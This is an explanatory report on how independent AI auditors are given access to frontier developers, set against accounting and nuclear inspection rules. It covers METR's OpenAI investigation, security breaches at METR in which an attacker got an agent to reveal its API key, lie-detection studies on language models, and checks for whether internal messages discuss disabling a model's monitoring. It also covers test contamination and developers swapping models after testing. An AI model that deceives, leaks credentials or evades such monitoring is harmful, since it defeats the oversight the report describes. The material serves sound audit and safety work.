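Critics said that no other industry would call this inquiry independent. OpenAI had set the dates, limited the questions, supplied the evidence and kept the right to cut the text, and METR needed OpenAI's goodwill to be invited back. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* nevertheless described the work as a "third-party assessment" and announced that METR and Redwood would publish an independent report.

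Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute, a policy research non-profit, thinks AI companies could give inspectors the kind of access they get in nuclear power and aviation, where companies also care about intellectual property. Secrecy alone is therefore a poor reason to refuse access. But nuclear and aviation inspectors usually have legal authority under a law or treaty, while METR had only an invitation.

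In OpenAI's defence, it gave the access voluntarily while its own investigation was still running, and expanded it when the investigators asked for more, tripling their time on site and letting them run their analysis ten times faster. METR said the wider data greatly strengthened the report and called the exercise "an excellent precedent". Without the exercise, the public would have had to rely mostly on the accounts of OpenAI and Hugging Face.

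By allowing the extra visits, OpenAI showed that it was willing to answer criticism with more evidence. But the investigators substantially revised their report after each return visit, so a report based only on the original two days would have been much worse, and OpenAI alone could decide whether to allow a third. We can't tell from one case whether it would have been as willing to allow more visits if the early drafts had been more damaging.

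Some critics thought METR should have withdrawn rather than sign a report with these limits. Whether withdrawing would have been better depends on how people read the report. Readers who take it as an answer to seven narrow questions learn more than OpenAI's own account could tell them, but those who assume that an "independent investigation" also examined the safeguards and the training are worse informed than before.

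The investigators admitted that their relationship with OpenAI had affected their work. They knew that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders again, and wrote that such considerations "impacted judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. They also changed the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they stood by their conclusions. The admission is credible because it could damage METR's reputation for independence. But the investigators didn't say which judgements changed or by how much, and only someone with access to the earlier drafts and the evidence could find out.

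### What a redaction statement tells a reader

Both METR reports open with a redaction statement. The statement in the report on the OpenAI investigation says that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing "that was important to our conclusions". So the auditors had seen the missing material and thought readers didn't need it. The statement doesn't specify how much was removed, and another expert might have thought the material important.

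A redaction statement also covers only material that the developer cut, not records the auditors never saw, questions outside the audit's scope, or criticisms the auditors softened or left out themselves. A report could accurately state that the developer cut nothing and still omit the most important fact about a model.

The value of a clean statement depends on how reliably the auditor flags important cuts. Suppose developers make an important cut in 20% of audits, and an auditor flags 70% of those. A reader who sees a clean statement should put the chance of an undisclosed important cut at about 7%. If the auditor flags only 30%, the chance is still about 15%, so the reader has learned little from the clean statement.

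METR sometimes flags serious cuts, as it did in its October 2026 assessment of Anthropic. This makes its clean statements more believable, because readers know it doesn't issue them automatically.

Describing what is missing would help even more. When a reader asked about the redactions in METR's 2025 evaluation of GPT-5, Lucas Sato of METR replied that they covered details of a checklist, some longer extracts of the model's reasoning and some background on an interim report, and that none affected the conclusions. A list like this lets readers judge whether the missing material could matter, without revealing any secrets.

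### The November 2026 contracts

The four assessors that OpenAI signed in November 2026 got more time and clearer rights. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will work inside OpenAI for four months. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. OpenAI can ask the team to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for removals simply because a finding is unfavourable.

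That rule improves on the August terms, but it will be hard to enforce when a passage is both confidential and embarrassing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes a procedure for resolving disputes, and how well it works will depend largely on who makes the final decision.

The contract also restricts what Apollo can publish from conversations with employees. Under the terms Mowshowitz quotes, Apollo must either establish what an employee said independently or get OpenAI to confirm it formally. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions. Employees can be wrong, so some confirmation is reasonable. But the requirement also gives OpenAI a say over its own staff's testimony, and such testimony can be important. At KPMG, an insider's suspicions exposed the stolen inspection lists. Apollo's right to report a refusal helps, because a developer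 that often refused would look as if it had something to hide.

The other contracts are narrower. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own tests for problems such as deception. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. METR can set its own priorities, but only within that run. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the programme as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Altman had promised.

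Goodfire, the fourth assessor, studies what happens inside models. Its work will mainly serve OpenAI's own researchers, although it will publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. He also relays a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and Goodfire turned it down. US patent examiners were more generous to firms that might later hire them, and a possible buyer could have a similar influence on a whole company. Goodfire's refusal is some evidence that it values its independence, but its owners could change their minds.

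### How access can do the work of a fee

METR has tried hard to avoid depending on developers' money. Its funding comes mainly from donations, and it says it can't accept any from employees of frontier AI companies. Its founder, Beth Barnes, has written that it had never accepted payment from a frontier developer for running an evaluation. But developers give it free use of their models, and several let it use them for other research too.

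Brundage and colleagues' estimates suggest that the $400,000 in OpenAI credits would have covered the cost of a basic AI audit. METR couldn't spend the credits on salaries, so they were less tempting than cash, and they cost OpenAI less than the list price. But METR could not easily have afforded the same analysis on its own, and continued free use of models is a benefit that a developer can withdraw.

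A donor could pay for those credits but can't buy access to an unreleased model or a company's internal records. "The evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation," as one reader commented under METR's summary of its Frontier Risk Report.

Harsh criticism of one developer may also make others less willing to give the auditor access. Suppose publishing it makes the criticised company 20 percentage points less likely to grant access again, and makes each of three other companies 5 points less likely. The auditor's expected loss of access is then nearly twice what it would be if the others didn't react. A payment can't easily have that effect, because one client's fee doesn't depend on what the auditor wrote about another.

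The usual remedies for dependence on fees would therefore make AI auditors only partly independent. Gujarat paid its pollution auditors from a central pool, but the plants were also required to let them in. If a central fund paid METR's costs, METR would still have to ask each developer for access.

An auditor may also soften a criticism because they believe this will benefit the public in the long run. The investigators at OpenAI worried that developers would stop inviting outsiders to look into serious incidents, which would be bad for everyone. Guaranteed access would help, because auditors could then publish harsh criticism without risking the next investigation.

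### Late disclosure of money at Epoch AI

Epoch AI, a research group, released a difficult mathematics test called FrontierMath in November 2024 without revealing that OpenAI had funded it. In December OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored about 25%, far above any earlier model. Epoch acknowledged the funding the same day, in a note added to its paper. Many of the mathematicians who had written the problems still didn't know about the funding, and it became widely known only in January 2025, after a contractor complained on an online forum.

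OpenAI also had access to most of the problems and their solutions. Epoch said OpenAI had agreed verbally not to train on them, and that Epoch was holding back some problems as a check. Epoch admitted it should have been more open, and said its contract had prevented it from disclosing the arrangement earlier.

Epoch was writing a test, not auditing OpenAI's safety, and nobody has shown that OpenAI misused the problems. The lower score of about 10% that Epoch measured for the public version of o3 in April 2025 isn't evidence of cheating, because that was a different version of the model, the set of problems had changed, and OpenAI may have used more computing power in its own test. The late disclosure still did harm, because people had to judge the December result without knowing who had paid for the test, and they had less reason to believe Epoch's explanation once it came. METR published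 the terms of its OpenAI investigation in the report itself, so readers could take them into account from the start.

### Friends, spouses and former colleagues

Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that one of the lead outside investigators at OpenAI is married to Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also recently left to work at METR. METR answered that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended, and that it doesn't take money from frontier developers.

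The answer about timing is a good one for the August report, but it doesn't cover later work, and METR agreed to further assessments at OpenAI in November. METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose in the relevant report any that remain. In a case like this, it could simply keep the investigator off work on OpenAI.

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not. METR had disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties to employees of AI companies" and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would generally be considered to have a conflict of interest. Gyges also argues that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

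AI companies and safety officials reply that the field has always been small, and that people who have worked at developers are well suited to testing models. Both points are true and explain why the ties exist, but they don't make the ties harmless. As Kwak argued of bank regulators, people may favour their own group without noticing.

Strict rules on ties to developers would make it harder for a group of METR's size to staff audits. METR lists about 25 technical staff. Suppose each has a 20% chance of a disqualifying tie to any given developer, and the ties are independent. METR could choose from about 20 people to audit one developer. If it allowed only people with no ties to any of four developers, it could choose from about 10.

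One argument for the stricter rule is that a tie to a rival can also distort a report. Anthropic says its evaluators should not hold shares in the company they evaluate. Someone with shares in OpenAI could meet that condition and still gain from a harsh report on Anthropic. Selling shares is much easier than ending a friendship, so an audit body could reasonably ban its auditors from holding shares in any developer, but require recusal for personal ties only when they are to the company under audit.

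## Ways to give AI auditors access without losing the secrets

If auditors could study a secret without being able to take it with them, developers would have fewer grounds for withholding records or cutting evidence from a report. Companies negotiating mergers already use some such methods, while others have been tried only once or twice on an AI model.

### What could leak, and how badly

Hurel and colleagues sort the dangers of giving auditors access into seven categories:

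| Risk | What happens |
|---|---|
| Model theft | Someone copies the weights, or trains an imitation on the model's answers |
| Capability reconstruction | Someone learns enough about the training to build a similar model |
| Model manipulation | Someone alters the model, for example by planting a hidden flaw |
| Safety bypass | Someone finds a way past the model's safeguards |
| Accidental exposure | Someone publishes or misplaces a secret by mistake |
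| Credential compromise | An intruder steals an auditor's password or key |
| Access persistence | An auditor's login still works after the audit, and an intruder uses it |

They developed the list in three online workshops in late 2025 with experts, including staff from AI companies, and rated each risk for each kind of access. (Their summary counts six kinds of access, but the matrix has eight rows.) A high rating means the attack would be much harder without that access, a medium rating means the access helps significantly, and a low rating means it helps only indirectly. The ratings are judgements informed by research and known incidents, and a developer can't use them to work out how often a leak will happen.

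When an auditor can question a model and read its answers, the matrix rates the risk of model theft as medium, because someone could send a huge number of questions and train an imitation on the answers. Ordinary customers can do much the same, which may be why the rating isn't high. But the same rating covers both final answers and raw chain of thought, and the chain of thought is probably far more useful to an imitator.

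Access to training data is rated a high risk for capability reconstruction, because the methods and data together amount to a blueprint. Hurel and colleagues suggest dividing this information into compartments, approving access person by person, and barring auditors by contract from competing with the developer.

The matrix has some gaps. It gives no rating for access persistence where an auditor can read weights or training data, although someone could do a lot of damage with a forgotten login to training records. The accompanying list of safeguards omits model manipulation, even though the matrix gives its worst ratings to the ability to alter a model. The list also makes the developer responsible for every technical safeguard, including secure logins, but in 2026 the best-documented security failures involving an AI auditor happened on the auditor's own systems.

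### The attacks on METR

METR (2026) described two incidents. In March, one of its researchers ran AI agents on a personal cloud server behind a Google login. A flaw in the web application, which the researcher had used AI to write, silently switched off the login and left the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and asked an agent for its API key, the password that lets software use a developer's models. Over three weeks, the attacker used up about $600,000 worth of credits.

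METR was slow to notice because its own tests use models heavily and often produce strange errors. The developer had also given it the credits for free, so there was no bill that might have alerted it, and the key had no spending limit. Fortunately, the researcher had no access to secrets, and the key worked only for public models.

In May, someone warned METR that hackers were targeting it, apparently for money and perhaps to reach unreleased models. The hackers used AI agents to search its public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and sent staff fraudulent messages. Around the same time, METR accidentally exposed one of its databases to queries through a public website. The database was supposed to hold nothing sensitive, but somebody had mistakenly put outputs from sensitive models in it. An independent security researcher found and reported the flaw. The hackers had probed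 the same part of the website, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the flaw or taken private data.

In February 2026 METR described its detailed system for keeping secrets, which has six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organisation. Only researchers working on an unreleased model's evaluation can see the model's answers, and everyone refers to the model by a codename such as "playful-panda". New staff practise deflecting awkward questions and learn to avoid less obvious leaks, such as putting a model's name in a calendar entry that appears on a meeting-room screen, or betting on a prediction market about something they know.

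These barriers limited the damage in March because the researcher whose key was stolen had no access to anything more valuable. They failed in May because people had left some sensitive data outside them. METR has since hired a security lead, moved its public websites onto separate systems, made its keys expire sooner and begun to monitor them for unusual use. A smaller auditor might not be able to afford all this.

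METR shared its account with several AI companies before publishing it and made minor wording changes. It may look worse than other auditors only because it discloses more, both about this and about the terms of its audits.

### Working on the developer's premises

Brundage and colleagues suggest that a developer keep its files in its own building and bring auditors there, or lend auditors laptops that it secures and monitors. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) add reading rooms, escorts and background checks, which other industries use routinely.

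Having auditors work on a monitored laptop makes it much harder to copy a large file such as the weights, and it would have kept the developer's data off a server like the one in METR's March incident. It does little to protect a training method that an auditor can remember. The auditor also loses some privacy, because the developer can see from the laptop which incident the auditor is investigating or what it plans to test next. An independent custodian could keep the laptop's logs and open them only if someone suspected a leak.

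The six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices was too short to test how well this prevents leaks, but one practical drawback was that the investigators needed return visits.

### Clean teams

A company considering buying a rival may need to know the rival's prices before the deal is certain. If its sales staff saw those prices and the deal fell through, they could use them to compete. So the company appoints a "clean team" that reads the confidential figures but takes no part in decisions where knowing them would create a conflict.

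An AI audit could work the same way. If an audit team needs to know whether a training method rewards a model for hiding its reasoning, two members could review the method, answer that question for their colleagues and keep the details to themselves. Those two would then not audit rival developers for an agreed period.

Only the clean team sees the method, so the rest of the auditors have to trust its answer. They may also miss the right follow-up question because they don't know what the method involves. A back-checker with the same clearance could read the method independently and compare answers with the clean team. Brundage and colleagues report that clean teams are common in mergers, but a training method is much harder to summarise than a price list, so that experience may not fully apply to AI audits.

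### Keys that expire and logs that people read

Charnock and colleagues recommend accounts that expire automatically, access limited to what each auditor's task requires, and a record of who opened which file. These standard security measures interfere little with the audit, provided the auditor can quickly renew an account when a question takes longer than expected.

METR's March incident shows the limits of these controls. If the attacker used the stolen credits at a steady rate, a key that expired after a week might have saved two-thirds of them. But the attacker had set up a way to get back into the server and could have collected the replacement key. A spending limit would have stopped the theft sooner. Logs can reveal who leaked a secret and may deter leaks, but someone has to read them and know what normal use looks like.

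### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is hardware that runs a computation so that neither the auditor nor the developer can read the other's inputs. The chip encrypts everything the enclave holds in memory, using a temporary key that it creates at the start and destroys at the end. The owner of the machine can switch the enclave off but can't read its contents.

OpenMined, a non-profit that builds privacy software, tried this in 2024 with Anthropic and the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute). *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes the pilot. GPT-2, an old public model, stood in for Anthropic's secret models, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the institute's secret tests. Agreeing on the test and running it took 28 minutes, including 71 seconds of computing time. OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind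 evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* acknowledges that the pilot protected no real secrets.

A second pilot did so in August 2026. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, report how AVERI, a non-profit research institute that promotes AI auditing, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on unpublished prompts about weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and other dangers. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts. The procedure goes roughly like this:

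1. The developer prepares the model and the code that runs it, and the auditor prepares the test questions and the code that applies them.
2. One of them starts an enclave on a cloud computing service.
3. Each asks the enclave for a signed description of the software it is running, and checks it.
4. If their code has to fit together closely, each gives the other a dummy model or dummy test to practise on.
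5. Each sends its real code and secrets to the enclave in encrypted form.
6. Each reviews the other's code. Either may hide parts of its code, but the hidden parts can use only operations from an approved list, none of which can send data out.
7. When both approve, the enclave runs the test, sends the results to whoever they agreed should have them, and shuts down.

In the Gemini pilot, the developers could not complete step 6. Rewriting Google's software to use only approved operations would have taken too much work, so the auditors couldn't inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this. The guarantee also depends on the cloud provider and the chipmaker not working together against a user. Here the provider was Google, which owned the model under test, and Google's services also signed and verified the description of the software. There is no sign that Google abused its position, but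 AVERI had to trust it more than the design was meant to require. Using an enclave on another company's cloud would have removed part of the problem.

The slowdown from encryption is small if engineers set the system up well. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, ran the same models on the same machine with and without the protection. Answering questions was about 1% to 3% slower with good settings, but 30% to 40% slower with some standard software. Training was 10% to 13% slower. Both work for Confidential.ai, a company in this business, but they published detailed settings that others can check. They tested only speed, not whether the protection holds, and used a single machine with eight chips.

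Google's pilot used a single chip and a small model. The largest models run on many machines at once, which Trask and colleagues identify as the next problem to solve. They also found that legal agreements and code review took more effort than the computing.

An auditor may want to examine a model's internal activity (the numbers it computes while producing an answer) as well as ask it questions. Tinfoil (2026), a company that hosts software in enclaves, describes a design by the Brussels think tank Pour Demain that would let an auditor record and alter this activity. Filters would restrict what the auditor could take away, since enough of those numbers might help someone reconstruct the model.

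### How a chip vouches for its software

Step 3 depends on hardware attestation. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into every enclave chip, and the chip uses them to sign messages. As each layer of software loads, the system computes its fingerprint, a short number that changes if even one character of the software is altered. The chip then signs a report containing all the fingerprints. The auditor checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and confirms that the report includes a random number generated for this check, which prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

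A fingerprint is of little use unless the auditor knows which software it belongs to. Ideally, the software is public and anyone can rebuild it and get the same fingerprint. In the Gemini pilot, the code for part of the operating software was public, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the exact builds because these included private signing keys. The lowest layer, inside the chip, is always secret, so the auditor has to trust the manufacturer about that layer.

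Real systems can also fail to fingerprint everything that matters. The security firm Trail of Bits examined a system that WhatsApp built to process private messages with AI inside enclaves. Its report, *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026), describes 28 problems, eight of them serious enough that attackers might have got around the privacy protection. For example, the system loaded some settings after taking the fingerprint, so a malicious insider at Meta could have used them to run harmful code without changing the fingerprint. The review led to fixes, but even a large company had made these mistakes, so an AI auditor should have an outside security firm examine an enclave before trusting it with secrets.

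Even perfect attestation proves only which software ran. The signature will still be valid if the test was too easy or the developer supplied a weaker model than the one it sells.

### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that it ran a computation correctly without revealing the secret data it used. The developer first publishes a fingerprint of its model's weights. When the auditor sends a question, the developer runs the model and returns the answer with a proof that weights with that fingerprint produced it. The auditor can check the proof without seeing the weights and, unlike with an enclave, without trusting a chipmaker.

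However, producing such a proof takes far more computing than running the model. Charnock and colleagues think that privacy tools of this kind probably need to become more efficient before auditors can rely on them for large computations. For now, they work better for smaller jobs, such as proving that a published average matches a set of secret test scores. In the basic version, the developer also sees the auditor's questions because it runs the model.

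### An AI that reads the records

Enclaves and proofs protect computations, but an auditor also needs to read documents. Brundage and colleagues suggest that an AI could read records too sensitive to share and report only a summary or an analysis. For example, an auditor might ask whether any internal messages discuss switching off a model's monitoring, and the AI would answer yes or no and give the number of messages that do.

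*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) tests a version of this in which a small language model inside an enclave answers questions about private records. A second program checks each answer for leaks, and the system rewrites any answer that reveals too much. The fastest model tested took 1.9 seconds per answer without the check, about 10.5 seconds with it and about 40 seconds with a rewrite. An auditor could therefore get 1,000 checked answers in about three hours if none needed a rewrite. The timings don't measure how many leaks the checker misses.

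Answers that are harmless individually can also reveal a secret when combined. Twenty well-chosen yes-or-no questions can identify one possibility out of about a million, so an auditor could reconstruct part of a training recipe without receiving a suspicious answer. The developer could limit the number of questions on its most sensitive topics or have someone review the whole series, but a strict limit would make it hard for the auditor to follow up on a surprising answer.

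The auditor has to trust the AI's reading, which can be slanted, as METR found when it used an OpenAI model to read transcripts. A cleared human could check a random sample. If the AI finds no mention of disabled monitoring in 10,000 messages, and a human reads a random 300 of them and finds none either, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the messages, or 100, mention it. But even one might change the verdict.

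### Keeping the test secret from the developer

An auditor also needs to keep its test questions secret from the developer. If the developer sees them before or during a test, they may end up, even by accident, in the training data of the developer's next model, which may then do well on the test without being any safer. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in about half of 31 models. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026), Google's researchers compare such a model to a student who has peeked at the exam.

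Questions that an auditor sends to a model over the internet normally reach the developer in readable form. Developers often promise by contract not to store them, but the auditor can't easily check. The Gemini pilot replaced the promise with an enclave and used prompts that no model had been exposed to. According to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026), AVERI alone decrypted and graded the answers in its test. A government could use the same method to test a model's knowledge of weapons without showing the developer classified questions.

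Secret tests can be unfair to the developer, which can't tell if a question was ambiguous or a grade was wrong. An independent checker could hold a copy of the questions and answers to look for such errors, and the auditor could publish some questions once it no longer needs them. The developer also can't watch for misuse inside an enclave, which matters if the auditor is testing a version of the model without safeguards. Requiring both sides to approve the code reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the questions stay hidden.

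Keeping test questions secret doesn't stop a developer from training on similar ones. If the developer knows that an auditor always tests for the same ten dangers, it can prepare the model for those ten and neglect others. Auditors would need to vary the topics as well as the questions.

### How much access is enough

These safeguards have less to protect when an auditor needs to see less. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) measured how much three simulated audits gained from deeper access, more questions to the model and a larger program to analyse the answers.

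In one case, the auditor estimated whether a simple model treated two groups differently. Deeper access hardly helped because the model's answers already contained the relevant information, and the auditor mostly needed more answers.

In another, a dishonest developer sometimes returned the model's answer to a question the auditor hadn't asked. An auditor who saw only yes-or-no answers did no better than chance, however many it collected. Given one faked and one honest answer, an auditor with access to the model's raw scores and all its internal layers could pick out the fake about 69% of the time on average. The layer closest to the question was particularly useful, probably because it still held details of the question that later layers had lost.

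The last audit used a detector to look for lies by four language models. The detector scored 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, when it had 3,000 examples but only the models' text and word probabilities. It scored 0.92 with only 100 examples and the activity of a single internal layer, and 0.98 with 3,000 examples and that layer. Adding the remaining layers barely improved the score. This suggests that a developer could get most of the benefit by revealing one layer's activity, perhaps inside an enclave, while keeping the weights secret.

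That would be a risky rule to write into a contract, though. When the detectors were tested on kinds of lies they hadn't been trained on, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies deeper access made the results worse. The models in the other two audits were tiny, with only five inputs each. The study covers access to models, not to documents or staff, so it can't show how much an auditor would learn from an incident report or an interview.

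Charnock and colleagues propose matching auditors' access to the risk. Questions and answers might be enough for a minor update, partial access to the model's internals would suit a significant jump in ability, and full access would suit a much larger jump or a case where the release decision depends on the audit. They based these levels on existing practice, research and discussions with experts, not on tests of how many dangers auditors find at each level.

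Time also limits what an auditor can do with its access. Outside evaluators had only a week each with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. That is long enough to find obvious problems but usually too short to design new tests or repeat failed ones. Charnock and colleagues point out that if auditors start earlier, the model may change considerably before its release, so they may end up testing a version that customers never use.

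### Checking that the tested model is the deployed one

Suppose an auditor has tested a model and wants to know whether the developer's customers are getting the same version.

An auditor that can only send questions can put the same ones to the test version and the public product and compare the answers. This reveals almost nothing secret and will expose a large difference, but it can easily miss a small one. If the public version misbehaves on one request in 1,000 and the tested version never does, 500 questions have only a 39% chance of triggering the fault. Comparing word probabilities would be much more sensitive, because two copies of a model should give nearly the same probabilities for the same text. But those probabilities can help an outsider work out the model's size and design. A dishonest developer could also send the auditor's questions to the tested version while giving customers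 a different one.

An auditor on the developer's premises could instead compare fingerprints of the weights. It would fingerprint the weights during the test, then pick a random sample of the servers that handle customers' requests and fingerprint the weights on those. If 5% of the servers ran a different version, a sample of 60 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. The auditor would learn something about how the company runs its servers but wouldn't need to see the weights. It would need to use its own fingerprinting program or at least inspect the developer's. A changed fingerprint can also be innocent, because companies often compress a model before release, so the auditor would have to test the compressed version or check how the developer made it.

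Enclaves could make the comparison automatic. The chip running the test would sign a fingerprint of the model's weights, and the chips serving customers would sign fingerprints of theirs, so anyone could check whether they matched. In *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations*, fingerprinting models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (the individual numbers in the weights) took about a minute per model. If the time grew in proportion, a model with a trillion parameters would take roughly two hours, but only once per version. The fingerprint would also have to cover the instructions and safety filters around the model, because changing those can change its behaviour even when the weights stay the same.

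The developer would then have to run its public service in enclaves too, and either accept a slowdown of a few per cent or pay for more chips. A developer unwilling to do that could still let an auditor fingerprint a random sample of servers every month, at short notice, using a program both had inspected.

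## Integrity and confidentiality rules in law and standards

A developer can refuse to let an auditor fingerprint its servers, read its logs or talk to its staff unless a law or contract requires it to allow this. American states began to write such requirements into law only in 2026. They could copy older rules for accountants and nuclear inspectors, who have faced the same problems of independence and secrecy for decades.

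### Rules for accountants and nuclear inspectors

In 2000 the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and about $27 million for other work for the company. Enron collapsed the following year, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act. Under the act, the audited company still pays the auditor, but a committee of independent directors has to choose the auditor and set the fee, so managers no longer hire the firm that checks them. Audit firms can't sell their audit clients services such as bookkeeping, and the lead partner has to hand over the client after five years. A firm can't audit a company if the company's chief executive or finance chief worked on its audit for that firm within the past year. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the auditors.

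The EU went further in 2014 and limited how long the whole firm may audit the same company. An audit firm can normally serve a listed company for ten years and must then stay away for four. Countries may extend the limit to 20 years if the company invites competing bids, or to 24 if two firms audit it jointly. The PCAOB considered a similar limit in 2011 but dropped the idea after companies and members of Congress objected.

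The EU also has a test for financial dependence. If one listed client provides more than 15% of an audit firm's income for three years in a row, the firm must tell the client's audit committee and discuss safeguards with it. An AI auditor whose income came entirely from equal client fees would need at least seven clients to stay below 15%, and there may not be seven frontier developers willing to hire it.

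The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) stations resident inspectors at nuclear power plants. It employs them, decides where they go and has long limited each to seven years at one site. Plants must give them the same immediate access as regular employees, and plant staff may not announce an inspector's arrival unless the inspector asks them to. Anthropic similarly describes METR's team as having "employee-like access", but METR has it by agreement rather than by law.

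### The first laws on AI audits

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). The annual audits begin in 2028 and check whether a developer has complied with the act, which includes following its own published safety framework. Neither California nor New York requires such audits (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). An earlier version of California's bill included independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed them to address opponents' concerns (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025).

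Massachusetts may require more. An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate's *Senate No. 3224* (2026) combines a yearly compliance audit with an evaluation, at least every 120 days, of how dangerous the developer's models are. A developer that faithfully follows a weak safety framework could pass the audit but fail the evaluation. The Senate passed a requirement for independent evaluators in July, but the House version of the bill has no such requirement. Mendelsohn (2026), in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*, reports that the two chambers were still negotiating in December and that the bill will die if they don't agree by 5 January 2027. The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill* describes Anthropic as at odds with other big tech companies over the bill.

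The table compares these rules with the older ones. Its information on Illinois comes from the audit clause in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* as engrossed, which is the text before final passage.

| | US company audits | EU audits of listed companies | US nuclear inspectors | Illinois audit clause | Massachusetts Senate amendment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
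| Who picks the auditor | Independent directors | Shareholders, advised by the audit committee | The regulator | The developer | The developer |
| Who pays | The company | The company | The government, which charges plants fees | The developer | The developer, unless other funding exists |
| Shares in the client | Banned for the audit team | Banned for the audit team | Banned | Auditor and developer may have no financial interest in each other; staff disclose conflicts | No financial dependence; staff disclose conflicts |
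| Longest stay | 5 years for the lead partner | 7 years for the lead partner, usually 10 for the firm | 7 years | No limit | No limit |
| Wait before joining the client | 1 year for top finance jobs | 2 years for senior jobs | No general ban, but limits on dealing with the regulator for the plant | None | None |
| Who checks the auditor | The PCAOB | National regulators | The NRC | No dedicated body | The attorney general sets standards and may publish ratings |
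| Penalty for leaking secrets | Lawsuits and professional discipline | Lawsuits and professional discipline | Dismissal and up to a year in prison | None specific to auditors | None specific to auditors |

The Illinois clause's rule on shares applies to the auditing organisation. For its staff, the clause only requires the report to disclose conflicts, so an analyst with $2 million of the developer's stock could apparently work on the audit. A strict ban would have drawbacks because people who leave AI companies usually can't cash in their shares for some time, as Koivula and Tlaie explain in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (2025).

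The Massachusetts amendment bans any "financial, operational or management dependence" on the developer. An evaluator would have to certify its independence to the attorney general and list its funding and its other recent work for the developer. That is stricter than the Illinois clause, but unlike the EU's rule, which uses 15%, the amendment doesn't specify how much income from one developer amounts to dependence. The attorney general could also rate evaluators, based partly on feedback from developers. Developers know whether an evaluator made factual mistakes, but they could also use their feedback to punish a strict one.

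Neither text requires rotation or a cooling-off period. The Massachusetts Legislature's *Amendment #166 to H5562* would have barred individual evaluators from working for the developer as an employee, consultant or board member for a year after their report was published. The House passed its bill without that amendment. The amendment would still have let an evaluator go straight to a rival developer, and US patent examiners favoured firms that might later hire them.

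Both texts let developers protect their secrets by requiring auditors to read material on the premises and by restricting note-taking and copying. The Massachusetts amendment adds that these measures must be reasonable. Without that requirement, a developer could forbid all notes and force an auditor to reconstruct thousands of pages from memory, although the auditor could argue that this denied it the access the law guarantees. An auditor that leaks could still be sued under its contract or prosecuted for theft of trade secrets.

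Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, Davis Wright Tremaine reports. The act covers companies with annual revenue above $500 million, so the first fine is at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. A developer that expects a damaging audit might prefer to pay the fine.

### Whether auditors should need a licence

In June 2026 two members of Congress, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, circulated a draft federal law that would have required audits twice a year. According to IAPP's *A View from DC*, states would have licensed the auditors and the law would have shielded them from liability. Such a shield protects small non-profit auditors from ruinous lawsuits but also reduces the penalty for a careless audit.

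Their FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would have the Department of Commerce set licensing standards. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, these would cover technical qualifications and institutional independence. Trahan's office writes in *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) that Congress's watchdog, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), would report every year on whether the auditors remained independent of the AI industry. Developers would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, so refusing access for a month could cost $30 million.

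According to BillTrack50's summary, the bill would also override state laws that impose new duties on AI developers in areas including auditing. This would probably displace the Illinois requirement. The bill was still before a House committee in September, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. Three senators were then drafting another bill, which Gold's sources in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (2026) considered the only one with a chance before 2027.

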